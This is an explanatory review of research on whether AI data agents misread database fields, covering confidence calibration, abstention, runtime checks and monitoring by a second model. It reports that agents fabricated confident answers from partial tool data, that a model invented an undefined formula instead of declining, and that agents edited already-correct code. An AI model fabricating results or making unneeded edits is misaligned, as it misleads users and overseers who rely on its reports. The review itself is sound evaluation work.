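A model can ignore a written description, so the alternative is to put the definitions into software called a semantic layer. For the Contoso stock table, a company could define "stock on hand" as the amount on the latest date. The model would request that measure by name and the software would write the SQL, so the model could not add up the daily counts. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that their results are a lower bound on what a semantic layer could achieve, because the layer provides the same information and adds guarantees.

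Pillai's main experiment, from July 2026, seems to support them. On 82 questions about invented car-dealership data, Claude Opus 4.8 got 41 right when it had only the approved definitions of measures and categories. With GROUND, which also checked each query and sent back any that broke a rule, the same model got 78 right.

But GROUND also gave the model more information, including how to join the tables, how to interpret time periods and which dealers' data each user was allowed to see. Only 9 of the 82 questions led to a revised query. Even if every revision turned a wrong answer into a right one, that would explain 9 of the 37 extra correct answers. The other 28 most likely came from the additional information.

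Pillai emphasises that GROUND never showed users data they weren't allowed to see, whereas the model with definitions alone showed them such data on 35% of questions. That model hadn't received the access rules, so the comparison doesn't test whether it would have followed them. Pillai also scored GROUND's queries with the same checks that GROUND had used to correct them. A query can also follow the rules and still return the wrong result. On 40 deliberately difficult questions about vehicle safety, Llama 3.3 70B with GROUND never broke a filter or access rule, but only about 25% of its results were correct.

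Khoeurn and colleagues provide a better comparison because they kept the information roughly equal. In one version of their agent, the model sent a structured request to a tool that compiled it into SQL using the semantic layer's definitions. In the other, the model could only look up the column and formula behind each business term, and had to write the query itself. Across 332 tasks, these were the success rates for the two stronger models:

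| Model and database | With compiler (%) | With lookup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 |

The lookup did better in all eight settings the researchers tested, including those with a smaller model or databases with coded names, and the difference was statistically significant in six. This counts against the idea that compiled definitions always improve on written ones. The compiler could join only directly connected tables, and 67 of the 436 measures for BigQuery, Google's cloud database, didn't work. The models spent many steps trying to get around these limits.

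The experiment still doesn't fully test enforcement, because the model with the compiler could write its own final query. On BigQuery, Gemini built on the compiler's SQL in only about 10 of 197 tasks per run. Those answers were correct 97% of the time, but the model may have used the compiler's SQL mainly for easy questions. A company that allowed only compiled queries would probably get fewer wrong numbers but leave more questions unanswered.

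That trade can be worthwhile if refusing is sometimes the right response. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built a test in which about half of the correct responses are to ask for clarification, abstain or refuse. On 80 of its tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model governed by software rules scored 23.7 percentage points higher than a 32-billion-parameter model with a direct prompt. The larger model had none of the rules or checks, so the difference reflects the whole system, not enforcement alone.

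Enforcement also depends on someone having defined the right measures. When a user asked GROUND for a year-over-year change, a measure that the semantic layer didn't include, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs instead of refusing. If the person who defines "messages per month" for the forum counts messages by their thread's opening date, the software will apply that definition to every query, and every report will show the same false decline.

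## Does an AI analyst's confidence reveal a misreading?

If an agent were less confident whenever it had to guess what a column meant, people could check its least confident answers and rely on the rest, even when a field's description was missing or wrong. Researchers mostly measure a model's confidence by asking it how sure it is, or by running the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agree.

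### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers group its answers into *M* bins by confidence, such as 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

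$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. If *c*⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and *c*⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

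$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-).$$

It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance.

Suppose two agents each answer ten questions and get seven right. Agent A reports 70% confidence in every answer. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, and a reader can't tell which three answers to check. Agent B reports 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence of 97.8% is far above its accuracy of 70%, so its ECE is 0.278.

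*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong. AUROC is more useful for finding misread fields because someone has to decide which answers to check.

### What models say about their own answers

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, April 2026) compares five ways of measuring a model's confidence. Two rely on the model's own judgement, either by having it state a percentage with its answer or by asking it in a second prompt whether the answer is correct. The other three measure disagreement between answers. Self-consistency asks the question five times, with some randomness, and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy uses the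 same five answers but measures how widely they are spread. Multi-Format Agreement presents the same table in several formats and compares the answers.

The five models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they read the tables as text without running code. These are the results for stated confidence on 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a test based on Wikipedia tables:

| Model | Correct (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | AUROC |
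|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 99.5 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 98.5 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 98.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6 | 95.5 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 88.9 | 0.81 |

Every model was overconfident by 23 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

A company could correct the overconfidence by testing a model on questions with known answers and then lowering its confidence scores to match its accuracy. When Voss did this with Llama, a standard method reduced ECE from 0.315 to 0.029 but left AUROC at 0.518. Lowering every score by the same rule keeps the answers in the same order, so the wrong ones remain just as hard to pick out. AUROC rose to 0.619 only when the correction also used information such as table size and question complexity.

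### How Multi-Format Agreement works

Multi-Format Agreement, which Voss introduced, has four steps:

1. A program writes the same table in four common formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV), which contain the same cells but arrange and punctuate them differently.
2. The model answers the question once for each version, with randomness turned off.
3. The program finds the most common of the four answers.
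4. The confidence score is the share of versions that led to that answer.

If three versions give 52 and one gives 25, the answer is 52 with 75% confidence. A model whose answer depends on the punctuation around the cells probably hasn't understood the table well. Voss reports accuracy above 85% when all four versions agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did.

On TableBench, a harder test with 836 questions, agreement-based methods did better than self-evaluation. Across the four models Voss tested with both, AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 for agreement and from 0.42 to 0.76 for self-evaluation. The 0.42 came from asking Gemini whether its answer was correct. Gemini gave slightly higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. It was an exception on WikiTableQuestions, where its stated confidence (0.81) did better than Multi-Format Agreement (0.78).

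### Newer models that run code

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, October 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with tools to inspect a database and run SQL. The model answered each question five times, and the confidence score was the share of runs whose result matched the answer shown to the user. AUROC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.75 on Spider, a standard set of database questions, and 0.74 on the harder BIRD. ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.06 on Spider and 0.10 on BIRD.

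Self-evaluation did better here than in most of Voss's tests. GPT-5.1 read each answer and its queries and estimated the probability that the answer was right. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.81 on Spider and 0.69 on BIRD. But the probabilities themselves were poor. On Spider, using the average accuracy as the probability for every answer would have given a smaller squared error.

Agreement between runs was less informative in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, July 2026), which used difficult questions from the same two sets. Various signals, including agreement, had an AUROC of about 0.61 to 0.68. The studies used different models and different rules for what counts as correct, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

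Longer analyses may be harder for an agent to judge. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex repeatedly answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the results of the other runs, and 0.18 when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The test measures whether an agent can predict how stable a conclusion is, not whether the conclusion is right.

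Running code may generally improve calibration. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with tools that give definite feedback, such as code interpreters, than with some other tools. But misreading a field usually causes no error, so that feedback does little to reveal the mistake.

### Why agreement can't expose a shared misreading

Agreement measures how stable an answer is. Suppose an agent does everything else correctly, but in a share *q* of its runs it takes pounds for kilograms. Two runs agree if both misread the column or neither does, so the chance that they agree is

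$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If the agent misreads the column in half of its runs, two runs agree only 50% of the time, and the frequent disagreement is a useful warning. If it misreads the column in 90% of runs, two runs agree 82% of the time. If it misreads the column in every run, they agree 100% of the time, as they would if it never misread the column.

Misread fields seem especially likely to produce this kind of agreement because the cause is often in the table itself. An agent that runs five times sees the same `weight` column, with no unit, each time. Reformatting the table doesn't help either. Voss presents it as an advantage that reformatting preserves all of a table's content, but that includes any misleading names. In the forum table, the column is called `date` in all four formats. An agent that takes it for the date of each message will report the same false decline every time, and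 Multi-Format Agreement will give it a confidence of 100%.

Changing the column names would be a better test. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced them with labels such as `feature1`, or shuffled them among the columns while leaving the data and descriptions unchanged. In a separate analysis with another agent framework, shuffling the names tended to affect the conclusions more than the other changes, which suggests that agents rely heavily on names. If an agent's answer about the forum changed when `date` became `feature1`, an analyst would know to check what that column means. But the agent may have relied on an accurate name, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

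### How often repeated runs agree on a wrong answer

Venkat and Anjali provide the closest test of this argument. These are their counts of right and wrong answers by how many of the five runs, including the one shown to the user, gave the same result:

| Runs that agreed | Spider, right | Spider, wrong | BIRD, right | BIRD, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 849 | 40 | 970 | 107 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 95 | 35 |
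| 2 or fewer | 34 | 26 | 110 | 107 |

Agreement between runs was useful overall. On BIRD, 90% of the answers with at least four matching runs were right, compared with 82.5% of all answers. But at least four runs also agreed on 107 of the 249 wrong answers on BIRD (43%) and 40 of the 73 wrong answers on Spider (55%).

Venkat and Anjali describe one way this could happen with a misread field. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, and the agent counts the rows whose location column names that state. It gets 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the first part of the site identifier. The example is illustrative, based on cases they have met in practice. They don't report how many of the 147 widely shared errors involved a misread field, so we can only infer that misread fields follow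 the same pattern.

The counts also depend on GPT-5.4, which decided whether each answer was right. Two people agreed with all ten of the decisions they checked, but ten is a small sample. Scoring mistakes can make agents seem to agree on wrong answers more often than they do. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), 52 of 61 consistent results on hard questions were scored as wrong, but in about 30% of those 52 the agent had given a correct answer in different words.

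Newer models can also repeat the same wrong answer when a question is altered. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions in October 2026. The study altered the questions, for example by rewording them, translating them or adding irrelevant text, and measured how consistent the answers were. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables, 271 of 327 wrong answers (83%) were highly consistent. These totals can count the same question several times, so there were fewer separate mistakes than wrong answers.

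Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the financial tests, the two models shared 159 highly consistent errors. If their errors had been independent, chance would have produced about 45 shared errors of any kind. Venkat and Anjali did improve the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80, by comparing GPT-5.1's Spider answers with one answer per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if both models take `date` at face value, they will report the same false decline.

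Better reasoning could make shared errors harder to detect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Althoubi also cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that appeared in every sample. These tests used mathematics and general knowledge questions, so the effect may differ for data analysis.

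### Asking about each assumption

A single confidence score can hide which assumption needs checking. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its code is correct but only 60% sure that a column is in kilograms. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is about 59%. A reader who sees only the 59% knows to be careful, but can't tell that the unit needs checking unless the agent reports the two figures separately.

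Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent's confidence in its interpretation of each field would reveal misreadings. It would help only if the agent were less confident in its wrong assumptions than in its correct ones, and the weak results for self-evaluation give some reason to doubt this. An agent that had never considered that values might be in pounds might still report 99% confidence that they are in kilograms.

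Evidence from software engineering suggests that stating an assumption doesn't usually lead an agent to correct it. In *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), four models each made five attempts to fix each of 50 software bugs. On 19 of the bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but none worked, and its failed fixes for the same bug tended to be similar. Mehta then told GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explain their understanding of the bug before editing any code. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8%.

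That test measured whether agents correct themselves, not whether stating an assumption helps the reader. A reader who knows the forum's software would immediately see the problem with "I assumed that `date` is when each message was sent", but one who doesn't might accept the assumption along with the answer.

### Offering more than one reading

An agent could also give the answer under each plausible reading. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) studied this in November 2026 with four current models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. One request was for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2, but dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50.

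The researchers created 204 tests like this one. Each had one request that left the choice of calculation open and two that each specified one of the calculations. The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and provide queries for other interpretations. Even so, in the tests where a model could do both calculations correctly, it gave both in response to the open request only 15% to 58% of the time, depending on the model.

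In a two-step method, the model first classified each request as clear or ambiguous, then answered each interpretation separately. Compared with giving a single answer, this method increased the share of ambiguous requests with every interpretation covered by 29 to 63 percentage points, without lowering precision on clear requests.

The tests cover choices about how to calculate something, which a careful reader can often spot in the question. To catch a misread field, the agent has to suspect that the column could mean something else. An agent that suspected this could report that forum activity has halved if `date` is when each message was sent, but that the recent figures are incomplete if `date` is when the thread opened. The manager could then find out which is true. Agents have the same difficulty with warnings about data in general. In DiscRun-Bench, they left out many hazards that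 the prompt hadn't named.

The agent could instead ask the user. *ABISS* (2026) tested ten models on database questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, with a simulated user who had the missing information. The models often failed to recognise ambiguous questions. Once they asked and got an answer, their SQL was nearly as accurate as when they had the information from the start, and one clarification was usually enough.

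Agents may be least likely to ask questions when nothing looks inconsistent. *PremiseSQL* (2026) tested 16 models on faulty database requests and found that they did far better when a request contained a contradiction than when it had an error of expression. A request to count messages by month contradicts nothing in the forum table, so an agent may not ask about it.

### Declining to answer

An agent can also abstain when it isn't confident enough. If the system that Venkat and Anjali tested withheld every answer with two or fewer matching runs, it would hold back 107 of the 249 wrong answers on BIRD and 110 of the 1,175 right ones. It would still show another 107 wrong answers without a warning, because at least four runs agreed on them.

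A stricter threshold blocks more wrong answers but leaves more questions unanswered. Richardson combined the judgements of models from two providers into a well-calibrated score, with an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.03. Even so, with one threshold, the system answered only 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong.

The wording of the prompt also affects when a model abstains. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that they would get 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and get 0.4 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of

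$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so a model that wants the most points should answer only if *p* is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts:

| Method | Questions answered (%) | Wrong among those answered (%) | Right answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
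| No option to abstain mentioned | 97.0 | 53.3 | 99.4 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0 | 22.0 | 46.8 |
| Points, confidence and principles | 56.4 | 35.5 | 80.8 |
| Lowest stated confidence withheld | 56.4 | 32.3 | 82.2 |

To find out how many right answers the model had lost by abstaining, the researchers made it guess the answers it had withheld. Simply telling it to say "I don't know" if it was unsure had made it withhold more than half of its right answers. The points system was much less wasteful, but for this model, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better. The study also left out questions that lacked necessary information, as questions about undocumented fields often do.

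Agents that act on a user's behalf may tend to act even when they should abstain. In another of Mehta's tests, the bug was already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

A model's decision to abstain also depends on its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured several older models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain on the questions where their confidence had been low. Artificially raising the internal confidence signal of one model, Gemma 3 27B, made it abstain less often, and lowering the signal made it abstain more often. If data agents work the same way, an agent that is sure `date` means the day a message was sent will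 report the false decline even when it is allowed to say "I don't know".

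## Which automatic checks have been tested, and what do they catch?

An agent that confidently misreads a field won't warn anyone or decline to answer, so something else has to catch the mistake. An automatic check compares two things, such as a query and the column it searches, or a total and the rows used to calculate it. It can catch a misread field only if the misreading creates a mismatch between the two.

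### Checking each step against the data

The Fail Loudly runtime, which Yan and colleagues also call RADAR, checks for such disagreements while the agent is still working. The agent chooses from eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query or submitting an answer. For most of them, it has to name the data it is using. The runtime then records what comes back, such as the columns and number of rows from a query, or the values, range and share of blanks from a column inspection.

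The runtime compares each new query with these records before running it. It rejects column names that don't exist. It also stops a query that would join two tables without specifying which rows belong together, the mistake that turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows.

Another rule covers filters. Suppose an agent counts the customers whose country is "United States", but the column holds only "USA" and "Canada". The query runs and returns zero. The runtime can reject it, but only after the agent has had every value in the column listed. If "United States" is missing from a preview of 20 rows, it could still be in row 21. Let *d* be the number of different values in the column, *L* the list the agent received and *τ* the longest list the runtime will produce. The list counts as complete if it has no repeats and

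$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = d.$$

The runtime then rejects any filter value that is not in *L*. This rule could have caught the search for `Q4 2025` in a column that stored `2025-Q4`, which passed every check in GROUND. But the runtime allows the query without this check if the agent has never listed the column or the query has a form the runtime doesn't recognise.

Yan and colleagues compared the runtime with DS-STAR on the 1,054 tasks of their audit, using the same model. They also removed parts of the runtime to see what each contributed:

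| System | Silent errors | KramaBench score | DA-Code score | DABStep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 32.9 |
| Fail Loudly runtime | 289 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Without checks, feedback and repair | 377 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Without initial evidence from the files | 409 | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 |

The checks, together with the feedback and repairs they trigger, prevented 88 silent errors. Showing the agent relevant rows and passages before it started prevented 120, so preparation helped at least as much as checking.

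The improvement also varied by type of error. Transformation errors fell from 12.4% of deliveries (about 120 cases) to 3.7% (38 cases). Errors of scope or selection, the category closest to misread fields, fell only from 17.6% (171 cases) to 15.6% (about 161 cases).

The runtime was also cheaper and faster than DS-STAR. On the 104 KramaBench tasks, it cost $1.16 in total and took 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. It did slightly worse on DABStep's easy questions, answering 58 of 72 correctly, while DS-STAR answered 62.

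A query based on the wrong unit passes all of these checks. If an agent sums a `weight` column as though it were in kilograms, the column exists, the query needs no filter or join, and the result is a single number of the right type. The runtime may have recorded that the values run from 95 to 310, but it has no rule for what weights in kilograms should look like. The filter rule applies only to text, so if the agent searches for patients over 100 kilograms with `weight > 100`, the query will pass and return nearly every adult in the table.

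### Asking about hazards before the work starts

Chen and Arifuzzaman tested a scaffold called Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve on their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench. The scaffold has four stages:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the task description once and writes down the goals, the files it will probably need and the topics the answer should cover.
2. **Run.** The agent does the work with this plan in its instructions, but may depart from it if the data contradict it.
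3. **Verify.** The model reviews the submitted answer, and a program checks the format of the output files.
4. **Resolve.** If the answer fails, the system sends corrections back to the agent or refers the case to a person.

The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without the scaffold on 39 combinations of task and prompt, three times each. The scaffold raised the rate at which Haiku surfaced caveats from 74% to 90%. It also helped on tasks whose prompt named no hazard, where the rate rose from 57% to 74%.

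Haiku's average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Better first attempts, which the researchers attribute to the plan, contributed 0.103 of that gain. Another 0.087 came from accepting answers that Haiku had wrapped in an extra layer of formatting, which is unrelated to understanding data. Retrying after a failed review added only 0.011, and lower scores with the scaffold on some tasks subtracted 0.019.

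Retries probably added so little partly because the reviewing model is given the answer and the format check but doesn't run any code on the data. If an agent reports that forum activity has halved, the reviewer gets a well-formatted answer and no sign that `date` is the day each thread opened. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest letting the reviewer run small tests on the data, but they haven't tried it.

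The scaffold used 1.36 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) on average, and almost four times as many on some tasks. It was still cheaper than switching to the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.82 without the scaffold at about four times the list price. The scaffold did not help the two weakest models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

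The evidence on misread fields is indirect. Haiku mentioned the unit conversion in almost every run without the scaffold, so the scaffold could add little there. The planning stage also depends on the task description, which contains nothing unusual when a manager asks whether a forum is still active. Even an agent that warns that the dates "may need checking" could still report the false decline.

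### Comparing the computation with a stated plan

A different approach is to make the agent commit to a computation in writing and then check that it carried out that computation. Dutta and Moharir call the property they want trace integrity. A trace is the record of how the agent got its answer, and it has to meet seven conditions:

- explicit: it states the filters, grouping, time period and measure
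- executable: it contains a query or program that runs
- schema-valid: the tables and columns it names exist
- operator-faithful: its operations match what the user asked for
- replayable: running it again on the same data gives the same result
- answer-consistent: the written answer follows from the result
- auditable: a reviewer can inspect it

The agent can produce such a record by filling in an execution contract before it writes its query. For a question about revenue per customer, the contract lists the tables, the column that links them, the customers to leave out, the period, and the numerator and denominator. A program can then compare the query with the contract and block the answer if, for example, the query includes trial accounts that the contract excludes.

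In Dutta and Moharir's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, one prompt asked for the query directly, one asked for a summary of the planned operations first, and one asked for a contract first:

| Prompt | Right answers | Traces that passed | Right answers whose trace failed | 95% interval for that share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 39 | 11 of 20 | 31.5–76.9 |
| Summary first | 22 | 43 | 13 of 22 | 36.4–79.3 |
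| Contract first | 24 | 40 | 11 of 24 | 25.6–67.2 |

The differences are too small to show that writing a contract helps. The summaries also created a new kind of mismatch, because some described operations that the query didn't perform. As a result, the written answer agreed with the query and any stated plan in 67% of cases with a summary, compared with 82% with a contract and 84% with neither.

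A consistent misreading can pass this kind of check. In the forum case, the contract might specify a count of all messages for each month in `date`, and the query does exactly that. The trace is explicit, it runs, the column exists, and a second run gives the same 100, 80 and 50. The answer follows from these numbers, and anyone can inspect the whole record. Only the condition about matching the user's request fails, because the manager wanted messages counted by the month people sent them. A program can't detect this by comparing the query with the contract, since the agent wrote both with the same mistaken belief about `date`.

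In the experiment, the program could use a reference query from the benchmark as a comparison for each question. A company that asks a new question has no such query. Even a reference query might not expose a wrong unit, because the critical mismatches include wrong joins, filters, groupings and totals but not a missing conversion from pounds to kilograms.

Dutta and Moharir also propose that an agent should normally plan its computation before it sees any values, so that it can't adjust the plan to fit a convenient result. They didn't test this, and it could make misread fields harder to catch, because an agent that hasn't seen the values can't notice that a weight column contains 7777 or that every message in a thread has the same date. They allow exceptions for tasks such as looking for outliers, as long as the agent records why it needed to see the values.

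### Monitoring by a second model

A stronger model monitoring an agent might catch mistakes that the agent misses. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) tested this by deliberately making an agent's tools fail. The study used four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5), nine kinds of fault and 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault.

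One of the faults, in which a tool returns only part of the data and gives no error message, closely resembles a misread field. In one run, an agent received half of a table's rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. The rows and the sum were correct, but the agent mistook those rows for the whole table. The researchers count any confident wrong answer as a fabrication, even one computed from real rows, like this one.

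When agents received partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. When the tool refused access, 15.3% did, and most agents reported that the data were unavailable. The risk from partial data is probably higher than 38.3%, because the fault happened to change nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

The monitor is a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each of the agent's steps and can send a correction. When the agent submits an answer, a program checks whether the answer's main numbers appear in any tool's output and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer passes, the second model checks only whether it addresses the right question. If the answer fails, the agent can revise it once.

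In an earlier version of the final check, the second model judged whether each answer was a fabrication. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were right, so the researchers moved most of the check into code.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the agent never to make up values, and a version in which the agent acted without writing out its reasoning. These are the results across all four models:

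| Set-up | Correct, all faults (%) | Fabricated, all faults (%) | Fabricated, partial data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6 | 17.3 | 38.3 |
| Full monitor | 56.3 | 10.8 | 32.1 |
| Monitor with a code-only final check | 54.7 | 13.4 | 40.7 |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9 | 13.7 | 40 |
| No written reasoning | 45.5 | 25.6 | 52 |

The monitor helped considerably overall but much less with partial data. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never stepped in, because only an error triggers it and none occurred. The final check didn't help much either, because when the program adds up the rows the agent received, it also gets $32,000 and the totals agree. The honesty prompt failed for a similar reason, since an agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete has no reason to think it is making anything up.

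The same recomputation sometimes rejected correct answers, including totals that an agent had converted to another unit, because a converted total differs from the plain sum of the column. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's own 11 steps.

### Telling the agent to check its results

Having the agent itself look for suspicious values would be cheaper. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents do this in 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. The 1,920 trials used six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In some trials a tool returned an error message, and in others it returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low.

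Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error message and 58.8% of trials where it returned a wrong value. But they reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so in some of the 58.8% they may have reported a problem without detecting the wrong value.

Kraishan then told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. When a tool returned wrong values, the detection rate was 60.6% without this instruction and 59.6% with it. A short warning had worked better in *Tools Fail*, a 2024 study that Kraishan cites, but models in that study only had to accept or reject a single output. A general instruction may not be enough to make an agent stop and question a number when it is following a plan in the middle of a long task.

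A misread field is harder for an agent to detect than the wrong values in Kraishan's test. Those values sometimes contradicted something the agent had already learned, such as the size of a fuel tank. The values in a misread field are correct, so they are likely to agree with everything else the agent has retrieved.

### Verifiers that run their own code

A reviewer that can query the data has more evidence than one that only reads the answer. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, DataPRM, to review work this way. The agent attempts a task several times, and DataPRM scores the steps of each attempt, running its own code to check whether the steps did what the agent intended. The system then keeps the attempt with the best score.

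Existing verifiers that couldn't run code were much less useful. On part of DABStep, using one to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 32.67% to 40.00%, but taking the most common answer did at least as well. These verifiers also missed errors that didn't stop the code from running. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map. The zone was missing from the saved picture, but the verifier marked the step as correct because the code had run without an error.

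The researchers report that using DataPRM to choose the attempt improved results by 11.28% on DABStep and 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench, a test based on scientific analyses. This takes substantial work, since the system has to run every task several times and the verifier has to be trained, which took more than 7,000 examples. If a column's name leads the agent to the same misreading in all 16 attempts, DataPRM has no correct attempt to choose.

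A much simpler check is to ask a model once whether the output is plausible. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that this took 3.2 seconds and led the system to correct three of five wrong answers, while all three right answers stayed right. The researchers chose these eight tasks for their difficulty, so the result is only weak evidence. A plausibility check should be best at catching absurd results, such as a stock total that is 1,000 times too large, and worst at catching believable errors, such as a false finding that a forum is in ordinary decline.

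### Testing ranges, units, totals and related fields

All of these methods rely on a model or on records of the agent's own work. A deterministic test instead applies a fixed rule the same way every time, such as "adult weights must be between 30 and 250 kilograms". It takes almost no compute, and it checks the data against a fact that the agent may not have considered.

How well a range test catches a wrong unit depends on the size of the error. Suppose the test accepts values from *L* to *U*, and the misreading makes every value appear *k* times too large. A true value *x* still passes if

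$$\frac{L}{k} \le x \le \frac{U}{k}.$$

For pounds mistaken for kilograms, *k* is about 2.2. With limits of 30 and 250, anyone who really weighs between 14 and 113 kilograms passes, which includes most adults. Testing the average works better. If a group averages 180 pounds, an agent that reads the column as kilograms will report an average of 180 kilograms, which no ordinary group of adults has. A range test would miss even the hundredfold error in the Gujarat accounts, because a state's accounts contain both small and enormous sums.

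A test that compares fields can be more precise. Suppose a table also gives height and body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. For a person who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 180 pounds, the recorded index is 26.7, but an agent that takes 180 as kilograms calculates 58.8, which is 2.2 times as high. The same ratio in every row suggests that the agent has misread the unit, since a typing error would affect only one row. This test needs a third column that someone calculated with the right unit.

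The forum table would fail a similar test if it included a thread identifier. One line of SQL could count the different dates within each thread, though someone would have to think of running it. If every thread has only one date, even a thread with 40 replies, the column almost certainly doesn't record when people sent their messages.

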